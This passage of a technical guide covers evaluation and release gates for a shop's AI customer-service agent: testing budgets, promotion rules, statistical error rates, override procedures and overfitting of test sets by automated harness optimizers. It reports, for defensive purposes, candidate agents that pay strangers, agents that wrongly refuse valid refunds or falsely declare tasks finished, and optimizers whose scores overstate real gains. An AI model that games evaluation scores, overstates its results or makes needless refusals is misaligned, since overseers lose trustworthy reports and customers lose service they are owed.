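| Meta-Harness, lowest cost above a floor | 70.02% | $1.16 | 39.78% | $0.62 |
| ParetoSaddler, quality end of frontier | 81.35% | $1.01 | 62.89% | $0.45 |
| ParetoSaddler, cost end of frontier | 79.60% | $0.92 | 62.11% | $0.47 |
| ParetoSaddler, lowest cost above a floor | 75.16% | $0.82 | 56.11% | $0.44 |

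AutoSaddler is the method ParetoSaddler builds on, and Meta-Harness is a rival that tests every edit on the full search set.

When Qian and colleagues searched for the cheapest ClawMark harness, a gate that accepted only cost reductions let through three edits, compared with 11 for the ParetoSaddler gate, and led to a worse harness. Part of the difference came from an edit that raised quality from 83.65% to 87.62% but also raised cost by 10.5%, so the cost-only gate would reject it. Later edits built on it to reach cheaper versions. A gate that compared simple averages without allowing for noise also did worse than ParetoSaddler, ending at 76.53% quality and $1.15 a task instead of 81.35% and $1.01.

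The comparisons between gates rest on single searches, and Yang and Xu's robot study showed how much search results can vary. The main GAIA2 result is better supported, because a second search also reached about 62% at $0.44 to $0.46. The editing model alone cost about $240 in the GAIA2 search, and the trials could have added as much as $4,300 at the original harness's price. At a saving of $0.33 a task, an owner would need up to about 14,000 tasks to recover both costs. Qian and colleagues didn't measure safety, so a cheaper harness from such a search still has to meet the shop's safety limits.

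### The budget for testing

The cost of testing one change is:

tasks × trials per task × versions × cost per trial

With 100 tasks, three trials and two versions, the shop pays 100 × 3 × 2 × $0.40 = $240. Doing this for 40 edits a month would cost $9,600, more than twice the $4,000 that the agent costs to run for customers. If the shop keeps its quick checks for edits and saves the full comparison for four releases, a month looks like this:

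| Testing | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before merging | 40 edits × 30 tasks × $0.40 | $480 |
| Nightly runs | 30 nights × 100 tasks × $0.40 | $1,200 |
| Release comparisons | 4 releases × $240 | $960 |
| Safety trials | 4 releases × 300 trials × $0.40 | $480 |
| Reading transcripts | 4 releases × 2 hours × $30 | $240 |
| Total | | $3,360 |

That is still a lot for this shop. A five-point drop in the success rate causes 500 more failures a month, which cost $1,000 to repair, so testing pays for itself only if it prevents several such losses, catches ones that would have lasted for months, or stops a serious error. The nightly run is the first place to save. Running it every other night would save $600 and delay the discovery of some faults by a day, without affecting the release comparison. Testing costs more for more expensive agents. Bhardwaj calculates that a single check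 of 50 scenarios with 100 trials each, at $5 to $15 a trial, would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

A few trial runs predict the cost of a large test better than the agent does. In Bai and colleagues' study, models' predictions of their own token use were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a single 11-cent run predicted a programming task's cost under other descriptions and settings to within about 36%. Replacing a full specification with a plain description raised token use by 29.7%, so the shop may underestimate its live costs if its test customers explain themselves better than real ones do.

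The shop can save money in several ways without weakening the comparison. It can run ordinary software tests first, so that it doesn't spend $240 on trials of a broken template, and keep the unchanging part of the prompt at the beginning so that the cache discount applies. It can also grade with code, use sequential tests, and reuse the baseline's stored results while they remain valid.

Leaving out difficult tasks weakens the comparison and distorts the cost estimate. On the programming tasks that Srinivasan and Menzies studied, the hardest tasks cost $4.38 per attempt and the medium-difficulty tasks cost $2.59. Estimating from the medium tasks alone understated the cost of the full set by 20%. A team that tests on a subset should draw the tasks for its cost estimate at random.

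*Successive halving* lets a developer choose among many drafts without testing all of them in full. The developer spends the same small amount on each draft, drops the worse half, and repeats the process with the rest. Srinivasan and Menzies replayed this method on 34 recorded runs that had cost $5,400 in all. With $354, it picked, 80% of the time, an affordable agent statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one. The replay assumed the cost of each trial was known in advance, which it never is in a live test. Even with a quarter of the full budget, the method found the actual best agent only 60.5% of the time. The shop could use it to narrow eight drafts of a prompt to one, then pay for the full comparison with fresh trials, since the winning draft's score is probably due partly to luck.

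## Combining behaviour, safety and cost in one promotion rule

For each candidate, the shop now has a change in success rate, a count of unsafe actions and a change in cost. These results often disagree, so the promotion gate needs a rule for combining them. Suppose four new candidates are ready, and the baseline made no unsafe payments in 300 safety trials of its own:

| Candidate | Change in success rate, in points (95% interval) | Unsafe payments | Change in cost |
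|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 (−3.8 to +11.8) | 0 of 300 | +5% |
| B | +9 (+2 to +16) | 3 of 300 | −10% |
| C | −1 (−4 to +2) | 0 of 300 | −35% |
| D | +1 (−7 to +9) | 0 of 300 | −20% |

A has the same success figures as the order-number edit, but this time without a payment to a stranger. Four common kinds of rule would each choose a different candidate:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Every limit must be met | C |
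| Highest weighted sum | B |
| Strict order of priority: safety, then success, then cost | A |
| No loss on any measure and a gain on at least one | D |

### Every limit must be met

The shop could require a candidate to meet four conditions, all fixed before the test:

1. The whole interval for the change in success rate lies above −5 points.
2. The safety trials contain no grave event, and there are enough of them to put the upper bound on its rate at 1%.
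3. The average cost rises by at most 10%.
4. The candidate shows a gain, which means either that its whole success interval lies above zero or that it cuts cost by at least 20%.

Only C meets all four, so the shop promotes it. Its success rate may have fallen slightly, but it cuts the provider's monthly bill from $4,000 to $2,600. Even a 4-point loss, the low end of its interval, would add only $800 a month in repairs.

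A meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. It is safe to ship, but the shop has no good evidence that it is better than the baseline. Showing a real 4-point gain would take about 780 tasks, so the shop may reasonably drop A. If the law required A's new wording, the shop could waive the fourth condition, as long as it decided this before the test.

B has the largest gain in success, but the shop rejects it because it paid three strangers. The developer can make the payment tool block such payments and test the repaired version as a new candidate. The repaired version may well keep the gain.

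D's interval reaches down to −7, so the shop can't rule out a loss of more than 5 points and holds D for more trials. If the estimate stays at +1, about 80% more data would bring the low end above −5. The extra trials would also give a more precise estimate of the cost saving, which is exactly at the threshold and could easily be smaller. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) describes a gate with the same three verdicts, based on a loss function that penalises a false promotion more than a missed one. The gate promotes a change only when the evidence rules out every other conclusion, and otherwise requires another trial or the missing records.

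Under this kind of rule, no improvement in success or cost can make up for breaking the safety limit, but differences within a limit don't count. If the shop allows needless refusals in up to 5% of permitted requests, a candidate shown to refuse 4% meets the limit just as well as one that refuses 1%.

Spotify uses a rule of this kind for experiments on its live users. As Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, a change ships only if it meets these requirements:

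- At least one success measure improves significantly.
- Every "guardrail" measure stays within its non-inferiority margin.
- No measure declines significantly.
- Checks on the experiment itself find no fault, such as an unexpected split of users between the versions.

For a change meant to increase music listening, podcast listening could be a guardrail.

Adding guardrails makes it harder for a good change to pass. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change, all ten will clear it only 0.8^10 = 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues solve this by dividing the permitted chance of wrongly stopping a good change among the guardrails and the success test, which means each test needs more power. If the shop treats its first three conditions as guardrails and wants a good candidate to pass 80% of the time, each of the four tests can wrongly stop it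 only 20% / 4 = 5% of the time. Raising a comparison's power from 80% to 95% takes about two-thirds more tasks.

The guardrails don't need a stricter significance level, because a bad change has to pass all of them. The fourth condition needs a stricter level because it gives a candidate two chances to show a gain by luck. Schultzberg and colleagues' correction would halve the usual false-alarm rate for each of the two tests.

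### A weighted sum

A weighted sum converts each result into points and adds them up. Suppose the shop gives a candidate one point for each percentage point of success and 0.2 points for each percent of cost saved, then subtracts one point for each percentage point of trials with an unsafe payment:

| Candidate | Success | Cost | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | +9 | +2 | −1 | 10 |
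| C | −1 | +7 | 0 | 6 |
| D | +1 | +4 | 0 | 5 |

B wins easily, although it would pay about 100 strangers a month if the safety trials resemble live traffic. C would win if the shop raised the safety penalty from one point to six, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any penalty. For example, a version with B's unsafe payments and two more points of success than B would beat C even with the six-point penalty.

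Even weights meant to be cautious can favour B. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) proposes a "risk-first" score that weights policy compliance at 0.25 and workflow success at 0.15. With these weights, B would gain 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 for success and lose only 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 for safety. Maiorano avoids this by also treating compliance as a hard limit, so a version that violates policy fails regardless of its total score.

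In one of Maiorano's tests, a prompt that sorts customer-support tickets lost its main safety rules. On 60 tickets, sorting accuracy rose from 28.3% to 35.0%, a difference of only four tickets that could be chance, while policy compliance fell from 96.7% to zero. A weighted sum would probably have caught a fall that large, but it could easily miss one as small as B's.

Multiplying the scores doesn't solve the problem either. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) combines scores in a weighted geometric mean, which falls sharply when any one of them is low. But a version that behaves safely in 99% of trials still has a high safety score. With equal weights, B would get √(0.99 × 0.89) = 94%, compared with √(1.00 × 0.80) = 89% for the baseline. The paper therefore adds separate rules that block release after a prohibited event, however high the mean.

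### A strict order of priority

The shop could instead compare the candidates on safety first, on success only if they tie, and on cost only if they tie again. A, C and D tie on safety, and A has the highest success rate, so A wins. Its extra cost and the weak evidence for its gain don't affect the choice.

With a strict order, nobody has to decide how many points of success a wrong payment is worth. *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* (2026), a study of staff scheduling, gives this as an advantage over a weighted sum, which has to convert different units into a common score. Finding safe weights can also be difficult. In a small simulation in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026), a robot's priorities were, in order, to avoid walls, keep off a lawn and take a short path. Only 5 of 20 weight settings prevented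 every collision. The best of the five did about as well as the strict order, but raising the weight on keeping off the lawn from 3 to 10 sent the robot more than a centimetre into a wall in 189 of 200 runs.

However, a strict order that puts safety first gives safety too much weight in release decisions, because even a tiny gain in safety can justify any loss of success. For example, an agent that refuses every refund would rank above one that sends a refund to the wrong person once in a million conversations.

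A strict order also lets chance decide between equally safe versions. Suppose two versions both make unsafe payments in 0.2% of trials. After 300 trials each, their counts of unsafe payments will differ about 58% of the time, and the version with the lower count will win regardless of its success rate or cost. The shop could treat small differences as ties, but it would then have to decide how large a difference counts as a tie, much as it chooses a limit.

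### No loss anywhere, with a gain somewhere

This rule extends the dominance test from the cost frontier to safety. A fails because it costs more than the baseline, B because it paid three strangers, and C because its success rate fell by one point. D passes, even though the evidence about its success rate is the weakest of the four. If the shop instead required the intervals to rule out any loss, an edit that left the success rate unchanged would pass only about one time in forty.

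The rule doesn't let a gain on one measure offset a loss on another. But it compares each change only with the baseline, so if the baseline is unsafe, an equally unsafe change can still pass.

Systems that edit their own harness often use a version of this rule because they can apply it without a person setting prices. *Self-Harness* (2026) accepted an edit only if it didn't lower the pass rate. With this rule, it improved the pass rate in all nine combinations of model and benchmark it tried. The paper says that higher-stakes edits would need a stronger gate. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) allows a small loss. It accepts an edit that raises the share of correct decisions by at least 10 points on the cases the edit is meant to repair and lowers it by at most 2 points on a separate buffer of cases. ParetoSaddler's gate was even looser. A rule that permits small losses works much like a set of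 limits.

### When weights make sense

Limits can rule out changes that most people would want. Suppose a fifth candidate makes no unsafe payments, raises success from 80% to 92% and costs 11% more to run. It misses the shop's cost limit by one percentage point. Rejecting it would be a mistake, because its total cost per task, including $2 repairs, falls from $0.80 to $0.60, saving about $2,000 a month.

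The best argument for using weights is that some results already have prices. The shop's cost per task with repairs is a weighted sum, with weights taken from its accounts. On this measure, A costs $0.74 a task, B $0.58, C $0.68 and D $0.70.

B is cheapest only because the sum leaves out the payments to strangers. If 1% of conversations lose $35 each, that adds $0.35 per task and brings B to $0.93, more than the baseline. Including a realistic cost for wrong payments would also rule out B. But nobody at the shop can put a dollar figure on giving a customer's address to their stalker, and the shop shouldn't release an agent based on a guess about that.

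It therefore seems best to set limits first and use weights only for measures that can reasonably be priced. Several systems combine limits and scores this way. The time-series harness in *Aion* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) discards any result that fails a validity check and ranks the rest by score. *SEPM* (2026), which updates written procedures for groups of agents, requires a new procedure to pass safety and other checks, and then to show an average net benefit of at least zero over all recorded trials, including failed ones. The shop could likewise replace its separate cost limit and gain requirement with a minimum saving in total cost per task, while keeping the safety limit and a floor on success.

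A weighted sum can exclude a balanced option even when the weights are sensible. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that a weighted sum can't reach some parts of a Pareto frontier. For example, if three versions score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two measures, no choice of weights makes the third win, even though neither of the others dominates it. The shop should look at the full table of results before accepting the winner.

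### Four weeks of a working gate

Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) follows a gate with five limits through four weeks of development. The system was a marketing assistant made up of eight specialised agents, which the company was testing internally before its first launch. Each time a developer merged a change, the gate ran a set of test questions that grew from 59 to 133 over the period, apart from a few smaller diagnostic runs. To pass, a version had to meet all of these thresholds:

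| Measure | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | at least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept across turns | at least 90% | 100% every time |
| 95th percentile of response time | under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers citing evidence when needed | at least 80% | 50% to 100% |

The gate promoted a version that met every threshold, rolled back one that fell below 70% of any threshold, and held anything in between for a person to examine. Of the 38 runs, it promoted 36, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only half the answers that needed evidence cited any.

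Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed:

| Gate | Promotions | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| All five measures | 36 | 2 |
| Without evidence | 38 | 0 |
| Without safety | 36 | 2 |
| Task completion and response time only | 38 | 0 |
| Ordinary software tests only | 38 | 0 |

The table shows that the evidence measure caught a fault the other measures missed, but not that the gate as a whole makes good decisions. The study covers one system, and one measure caused both rollbacks, probably because of the same fault. Removing the safety measure changed nothing, so the study can't show whether that threshold was useful. The gate never returned the middle verdict, "hold".

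Maiorano counts the two rollbacks as severe failures and reports that no promoted version led to a later rollback. Both judgments rely on the gate's own thresholds. User complaints or a separate expert review would have been a better check on the decisions.

The thresholds were also loose. Before the study, the assistant had completed about 92% to 95% of tasks, so its completion rate could have fallen by 12 percentage points and still passed. The gate never compared a version with the one before it. Because the safety limit was a pass rate, a run could fail some safety tests and still be promoted, and 34 of the 36 promoted runs had failed at least one. A version that failed 30% of its safety tests would have been held for review rather than rolled back, because the rollback threshold was a 66.5% pass rate. The shop could not use that threshold for payments to strangers. Cost wasn't one of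 the five criteria, although the system recorded the tokens used.

In a separate check, two people and a stronger model reviewed 60 answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. The model disagreed with the gate on 22 of them. In 13, it accepted an answer that the gate had failed, usually for being too slow, which can't be seen from the text. In the other nine, it rejected an answer that the gate had passed, for reasons such as invented product features or an answer cut off in the middle. These nine are more worrying because a gate that combines its measures correctly can still promote a bad version if those measures miss the fault.

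A gate is software too, so it can have bugs. Maiorano's published pseudocode applies the same "less than" test to every measure, including response time, so it would roll back a version for being fast. The real gate evidently worked differently, since it promoted several fast versions. A team can catch such mistakes by running the gate on a few invented results before using it, such as those of the four candidates above, and checking that it returns the expected verdicts.

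### How often a statistical gate gets it wrong

Researchers can count wrong promotions in real releases only if they know which versions were truly worse. In a simulation, they know this because they set the true success rates. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) simulates the gate that an IT consulting firm uses to assess assistants that answer questions from company documents.

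The AGO gate estimates the probability that the candidate's pass rate is more than 3 points below the baseline's. It blocks the candidate if this probability is at least 80%, sends the candidate to a person if the probability is at least 40% but below 80%, and promotes the candidate otherwise. Zeloni and colleagues compared this gate with a naive one that promotes any candidate whose observed pass rate is no more than 3 points below the baseline's.

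They simulated candidates that were 5 points worse than the baseline, equal to it or 5 points better, with 1,000 comparisons for each size of test. These are the results for the smallest and largest tests:

| True change in pass rate | Test cases | Naive gate promotes | AGO gate promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% |
| 5 points worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| None | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% |
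| None | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| 5 points better | 20 | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| 5 points better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Across all five sizes tested, the naive gate promoted 29% to 42% of the worsened candidates and the AGO gate promoted 22% to 35%. But the AGO gate also delayed or blocked more of the improved candidates. With 20 cases, it stopped 28.5% of them, compared with 23.3% for the naive gate. With 100 cases, it stopped 4.1%, compared with 2.3%. A looser AGO setting, which called for review only at 50%, promoted 30% to 44% of the worsened candidates, no better than the naive gate.

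The improvement seems to come more from the AGO gate being stricter than from its use of probabilities. By a rough calculation, with 200 cases, a naive gate that allowed a drop of about 2 points instead of 3 would have made nearly the same decisions. The probabilities still help with small tests, where they show how uncertain the result is.

Even the stricter setting promotes more than a fifth of candidates that are 5 points worse, because it blocks a candidate only when there is evidence of a loss. The shop's first condition instead requires evidence against a loss. On the same 200 simulated cases, it would promote only about 2.5% of the worsened candidates, but also only about 31% of the unchanged ones and 89% of the improved ones. Comparing the versions task by task would raise the percentages for unchanged and improved candidates.

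These simulations test only the statistical part of the gate. AGO also has a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaks of personal data, that block a release regardless of the statistical results. It has a fourth verdict, "not evaluable", for runs without usable evidence, so a version can't pass just because a grader crashed. The shop should do the same, because if the payments database is offline during the safety trials, a check could find no wrong payments even if there were some.

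### Fixing the criteria before the run

The other limits, like the non-inferiority margin, have to be fixed before the test. In *42 percent rolled back*, Spotify warns that people will otherwise explain away every regression. Someone who wanted to ship B could argue that three wrong payments in 300 were bad luck.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, give an unusually complete list of what to fix in advance. Their system has one agent write tests for a programming problem while another repairs the code. A model may propose a change to the harness that checks these tests, but only a person, the release owner, can start a trial or promote the result. Before either version runs, the release owner records:

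- the tasks, and the groups into which they fall;
- the main quality measure and the smallest gain that counts;
- the tasks on which the new version must not get worse;
- the model, sampling settings, time limits and rules for retries;
- the cost budget;
- how to treat infrastructure errors.

The last item prevents crashes from making a candidate look better. Suppose a candidate crashes the test environment on ten of the shop's hardest tasks. If the shop leaves these tasks out, the candidate's success rate goes up. Tao and colleagues' rules compare quality only on tasks where both versions ran properly, but they calculate the error rate and cost over every planned task, so the crashes would count against the candidate in those two measures.

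The new version replaces the old one only if it meets every criterion. If the team revises a rejected version, it must test the revision as a new candidate and keep the failed idea and its results on record. This makes it harder to try ten versions and report only the one that passed. The policy is sensible, but Tao and colleagues haven't tested it, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better releases.

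### Setting the thresholds

A threshold must account for both noise and harm. To measure the noise, Barking Iguana suggests running an unchanged system five times and using the spread between the best and worst scores as a band. A candidate passes if it scores at least as well as the current version and fails if it scores below it by more than the band. If the result falls in between, the team repeats the run. A second result within the band passes with a note in the release record, and a second result below the band fails.

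This costs the shop $200 and works fairly well for a single measure. If scores are normally distributed, the spread of five runs averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so an unchanged agent would fall below the band in roughly 5% of comparisons. But with four independent measures, each with its own band, a harmless change would fail at least one about 19% of the time.

The band shows only what the test can detect. An agent whose score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs typically has a band of about 5 points, so a candidate that loses 4 points could pass as "inconclusive". If a 4-point loss matters to the shop, it needs a larger test.

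To include harm, the shop can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a candidate is either 5 points better than the baseline or 5 points worse. A 5-point difference changes repair costs by $1,000 a month. If the shop promotes the worse version and takes three months to notice, it loses $3,000. If it holds the better version for a week of extra testing, it loses about $250. Holding is then the cheaper choice whenever the chance that the candidate is worse exceeds:

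250 / (3,000 + 250) ≈ 8%

By the same reasoning, AGO's review threshold of 40% suits a team for which a wrong promotion is only 1.5 times as bad as a wrong delay. A team that can spot and reverse a bad release within a day may be in that position. The calculation doesn't apply to payments to strangers or leaked addresses, where the limit is still one confirmed case. The 1% upper bound in the shop's rule sets how many clean trials the shop needs. It doesn't mean that the shop would accept wrong payments at that rate.

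Thresholds can compare a candidate with the current version or with a fixed standard. Barking Iguana prefers comparisons for most measures, because fixed floors become outdated as the agent improves. For example, Maiorano's floor was 80% for an assistant that usually completed more than 90% of tasks. But if the shop compares each release only with the one before, small losses can add up. Five releases in a row like C, each losing one point, would take the success rate from 80% to 75% without breaking the 5-point limit. The shop should also set a fixed floor, or occasionally compare the current version with one from six months ago.

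Not every measure should be able to block a release. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by trial and error, sets thresholds separately for each family of models and records them in advance. Some failures block promotion, while others lead to a new evaluation. Low variety in the model's outputs triggers further tests but never blocks promotion by itself. In AGO, model-graded measures can trigger a review but can't block a release until the team has checked the grader against human labels, using at least 100 cases for an important decision. Zeloni and colleagues found that a cheap grader was barely better than chance at spotting answers that went beyond their sources, even though its output was always correctly formatted.

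### Who may override the gate

Eventually, somebody will want to release a candidate that failed the gate. Suppose the shop's carrier goes on strike and the agent keeps promising deliveries that won't arrive. A corrected prompt meets the safety and success limits but costs 13% more, and the shop allows an increase of only 10%. Releasing it is clearly better than misleading customers for another week. If the shop has no procedure for exceptions, whoever has the right permissions will probably switch the gate off without recording the reason.

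Barking Iguana recommends giving one named role the power to override. The person in that role must write down a reason, and the override expires after one release. A version released this way goes to a smaller share of users than usual, for longer, with more sensitive alarms. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* also recommends appointing one person to make the final decision when a team disagrees about what counts as a good answer. At the shop, this person could be the head of customer support. It shouldn't be the developer who wrote the edit, because they have an interest in seeing it released.

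The record needs enough detail for someone else to judge the decision later. For the strike, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit missed | Cost up 13%, limit 10% |
| Other limits | All met, 0 of 300 unsafe |
| Reason | Agent promises deliveries during the carrier strike |
| Approved by | Head of customer support |
| Expires | At the next release |
| Follow-up | Developer shortens the prompt within a week |

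The shop should attach the saved record of the test run, including the thresholds. AGO saves fixed copies of its data and settings with every run so that a later edit to a threshold can't change what the record appears to show.

Some limits should have no override. AGO's list of critical failures still blocks a release even if somebody has mistakenly set one of those measures to "observe only". A confirmed payment to a stranger belongs on the shop's list. If the current version is causing harm and the only replacement has made such a payment, the shop can turn off the agent's access to refunds and have employees handle refunds until the repair is ready.

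Counting the overrides shows whether the limits are realistic. Barking Iguana considers two in a quarter healthy, while eleven would mean the thresholds are wrong or the evaluation set no longer resembles live use. These numbers are one practitioner's judgment, but overrides are easy to count. If most of the shop's overrides involve the cost limit, the shop should probably change that limit before it tests the next candidate.

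## Keeping the evaluation set honest under repeated use

The shop's developer reads a failed trial, edits the prompt, and tests the edit on the same 100 tasks that the trial came from. After a few dozen rounds, the prompt suits those tasks better than it suits customers' requests in general, and the score overstates how good the agent is. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. The developer has kept some edits that scored well by chance and others that help only on those 100 tasks.

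### How luck builds up

Yang and Xu's rule for keeping harness rewrites lets through a useless one about 28% of the time, as the section on noise explained. If the shop applied that rule to ten harmless but useless edits, it would promote 10 × 0.28 = 2.8 of them on average. The chance of promoting at least one would be:

1 − 0.72^10 ≈ 96%

If the shop tests ten prompt additions that have no effect, even a rule with a 4% false-alarm rate would promote at least one of them about a third of the time. The agent would be no worse, but its prompt would be longer and the shop would have recorded improvements that never happened.

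Choosing the best of several drafts causes a similar error. Suppose ten drafts are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks 1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points better than it is. With other numbers of drafts, the exaggeration is:

| Equal drafts tested | How much better the winner looks than it is |
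|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 40 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

The error is smaller when the drafts really differ, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit.

Running the winner again corrects for this luck, since the new trials played no part in the choice. But only new tasks can show whether the edit works outside this set. Suppose all three gift-card tasks in the set involve expired cards, and the developer adds the line "Gift cards can't be refunded." The agent will pass those three tasks however often the shop reruns them, but it will wrongly refuse a refund to every customer whose card is still valid.

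### What a developer can learn from totals alone

In practice, the shop bases each edit on the last result, which statisticians call *adaptive* reuse of a test set. Reuse would do limited damage if the shop wrote all its candidates before testing any of them. By the standard bound, measuring 100 candidates to a given accuracy with 95% confidence would then take only a little over twice as many tasks as measuring one. The bound doesn't apply to adaptive reuse because it assumes that no candidate depends on an earlier score.

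An extreme case shows how much a few total scores can reveal about a test's answers. Suppose someone who knows nothing about a test of 100 yes-or-no questions hands in 100 sheets of random answers and learns only the total score for each. Most scores are close to 50. The person reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below 50, which raises the average to about 54, then makes a final sheet from the majority answer to each question. That sheet scores about 79, but the person would still score about 50 on a new test.

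Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a scoring method that withstands attacks like this. They designed it for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly against one hidden test set. The organizer chooses a step in advance. When a submission beats the best reported score by more than the step, the organizer reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, the organizer repeats the old one. With a step of five points, six submissions in a row might go like this:

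| Actual score | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 80 | 80 |
| 83 | 80 |
| 78 | 80 |
| 86 | 85 |
| 89 | 85 |
| 91 | 90 |

Someone handing in random sheets would now see only a few new scores, and couldn't tell which of the other sheets were slightly more than half right. Blum and Hardt guarantee the accuracy only of the best score so far. An earlier proof rules out such methods for a seemingly very similar goal, but it doesn't apply to this more limited one. The Ladder also worked well on real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts such competitions.

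*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) argues that something like the Ladder is inevitable and works out what happens when an entrant has several accounts. Leaving out logarithmic factors, keeping the error within ε takes a number of test cases proportional to:

number of accounts / ε³

Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many cases. Five developers who each receive their own scores need five times as many cases as a team that shares one record.

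These guarantees don't help with a set as small as the shop's. For an error of 5 points, 1/ε³ is 8,000. The Ladder also assumes that each submission has one fixed score, but an agent's score varies, so a developer who resubmits the same agent often enough may record an improvement by luck. Because the method never reports a decline, it can't replace the promotion gate. The shop can still use its main idea by reserving some tasks and telling developers only whether a candidate met a margin fixed in advance.

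### Optimizers that edit against a score

A person might test 40 edits in a month, but automated optimizers such as AgentDevel and ParetoSaddler can test continuously, so they can make a task set's scores unreliable much faster.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-HARVEST*, describe an optimizer for agents that operate desktop software by looking at screenshots. They divided the 361 tasks of a benchmark called OSWorld-Verified at random into three groups. The optimizer may read everything about 80 *search* tasks, including transcripts and screenshots. For 80 *validation* tasks it receives only the average score. It has no access to the remaining 201 *test* tasks until the search is over. Each round has five steps:

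1. The agent attempts every search and validation task three times. (The optimizer reuses earlier runs if the harness hasn't changed.)
2. A model compares failed and successful runs of the same search task to find where they diverge.
3. It groups faults that occur in at least two tasks.
4. It edits the harness and writes down, before any test, how the agent's behaviour should change.
5. The edited harness attempts the same tasks three times each, and two gates decide whether to keep it.

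To pass the score gate, a change must not lower the average score on either the search or the validation tasks, and must raise it on at least one of the two sets. For the behaviour gate, a model without access to the scores compares the new search transcripts with the written predictions. More tasks must support each prediction than contradict it.

One search task asked the agent to rename a Chrome profile to "Thomas". The agent typed the name in all three runs, but two failed because it declared the task finished while the field was still open for editing. The optimizer found the same fault in a spreadsheet task and a presentation task, where the agent stopped without saving. Its edit blocks the agent's first attempt to finish while a change is uncommitted. The edit was predicted to make the agent commit the change before finishing, and the agent did so in all three new runs.

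The score gate alone lets many useless edits through. An edit with no effect has a roughly even chance of not lowering each of the two averages, so it passes on both about one time in four, at least until an edit scores well by luck and raises the averages that later edits must match. The optimizer may try five edits in a round, and if all five are useless, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 76%. When Yang and colleagues removed the behaviour gate, the optimizer kept eight edits instead of seven, but the gain on the test tasks fell from 10.2 points to 6.3. When they ran each task once during the search instead of three times, the gain fell to 4.4 points. Each of these gains comes from a single search with one model, and another search could give a different result.

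The three groups of tasks also provide a direct measurement of overfitting. These are the gains in percentage points for six models:

| Model | Search tasks | Validation tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.4 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.2 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 6.3 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 6.3 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 13.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
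| Average | 9.9 | 8.2 | 5.4 |

A team that looked only at the search tasks would have expected nearly twice the improvement it got. Hiding the validation transcripts helped, but the validation gain was still about 1.5 times the test gain. The optimizer couldn't tailor edits to particular validation tasks, but it kept the edits that happened to do well on them.

Some of the gap may have other causes. The test tasks were slightly easier, with an average starting score of 44.8% compared with 40.6% on the search tasks, so they left less room for improvement. All six models also used the same split, so their results aren't independent. Still, the 10.2-point gain on the test tasks is a fairer estimate of Qwen3-VL-32B's improvement than the headline 12.3 points, which covers all 361 tasks, including the 160 that guided the search.

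Much of the improvement was real. When Yang and colleagues moved the finished harness for GPT-5 to a separate benchmark of Windows tasks, changing only what Windows required, the score there rose from 50.9% to 64.8%.

In the AgentDevel experiment described earlier, the gap was far wider, with scores of 78.5% on development tasks and 34.2% on held-out ones. Zhang gives no starting score for the development tasks, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. Zhang lists several signs that it may be time to stop: few new fixes, a sustained rise in broken tasks, repeated rejections by the gate, and gains from a shrinking group of tasks. A person editing a prompt by hand could watch for the same signs.

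### Which tasks a developer may read

Reading failures is the best way to find out what is wrong with an agent, but it also leads developers to write edits for particular tasks. The shop can let developers read failures and still test their edits fairly by dividing its tasks as GUI-HARVEST does. Developers read the existing 100 tasks freely, and the shop writes another 100 that they never see. On these held-out tasks, developers learn only whether the candidate met the margin.

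The new set of 100 tasks costs $5,000, at $50 a task. Setting aside 40 of the existing tasks would be cheaper, but developers have already read many of those transcripts, and 40 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. Someone in customer support should write the new tasks from a random sample of recent conversations. Tasks based on known failures belong in the development set, because the developer has already seen what went wrong.

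This rule conflicts with the safety limits if the agent pays a stranger in a held-out task, because a person must read the transcript to confirm the payment. The head of customer support can read it and block the release without showing it to the developer, and can also check suspected grader faults. If the developer needs the details for a repair, the shop moves the task to the development set and writes a replacement. Leaving a task in the held-out set after a developer has read it inflates later scores.

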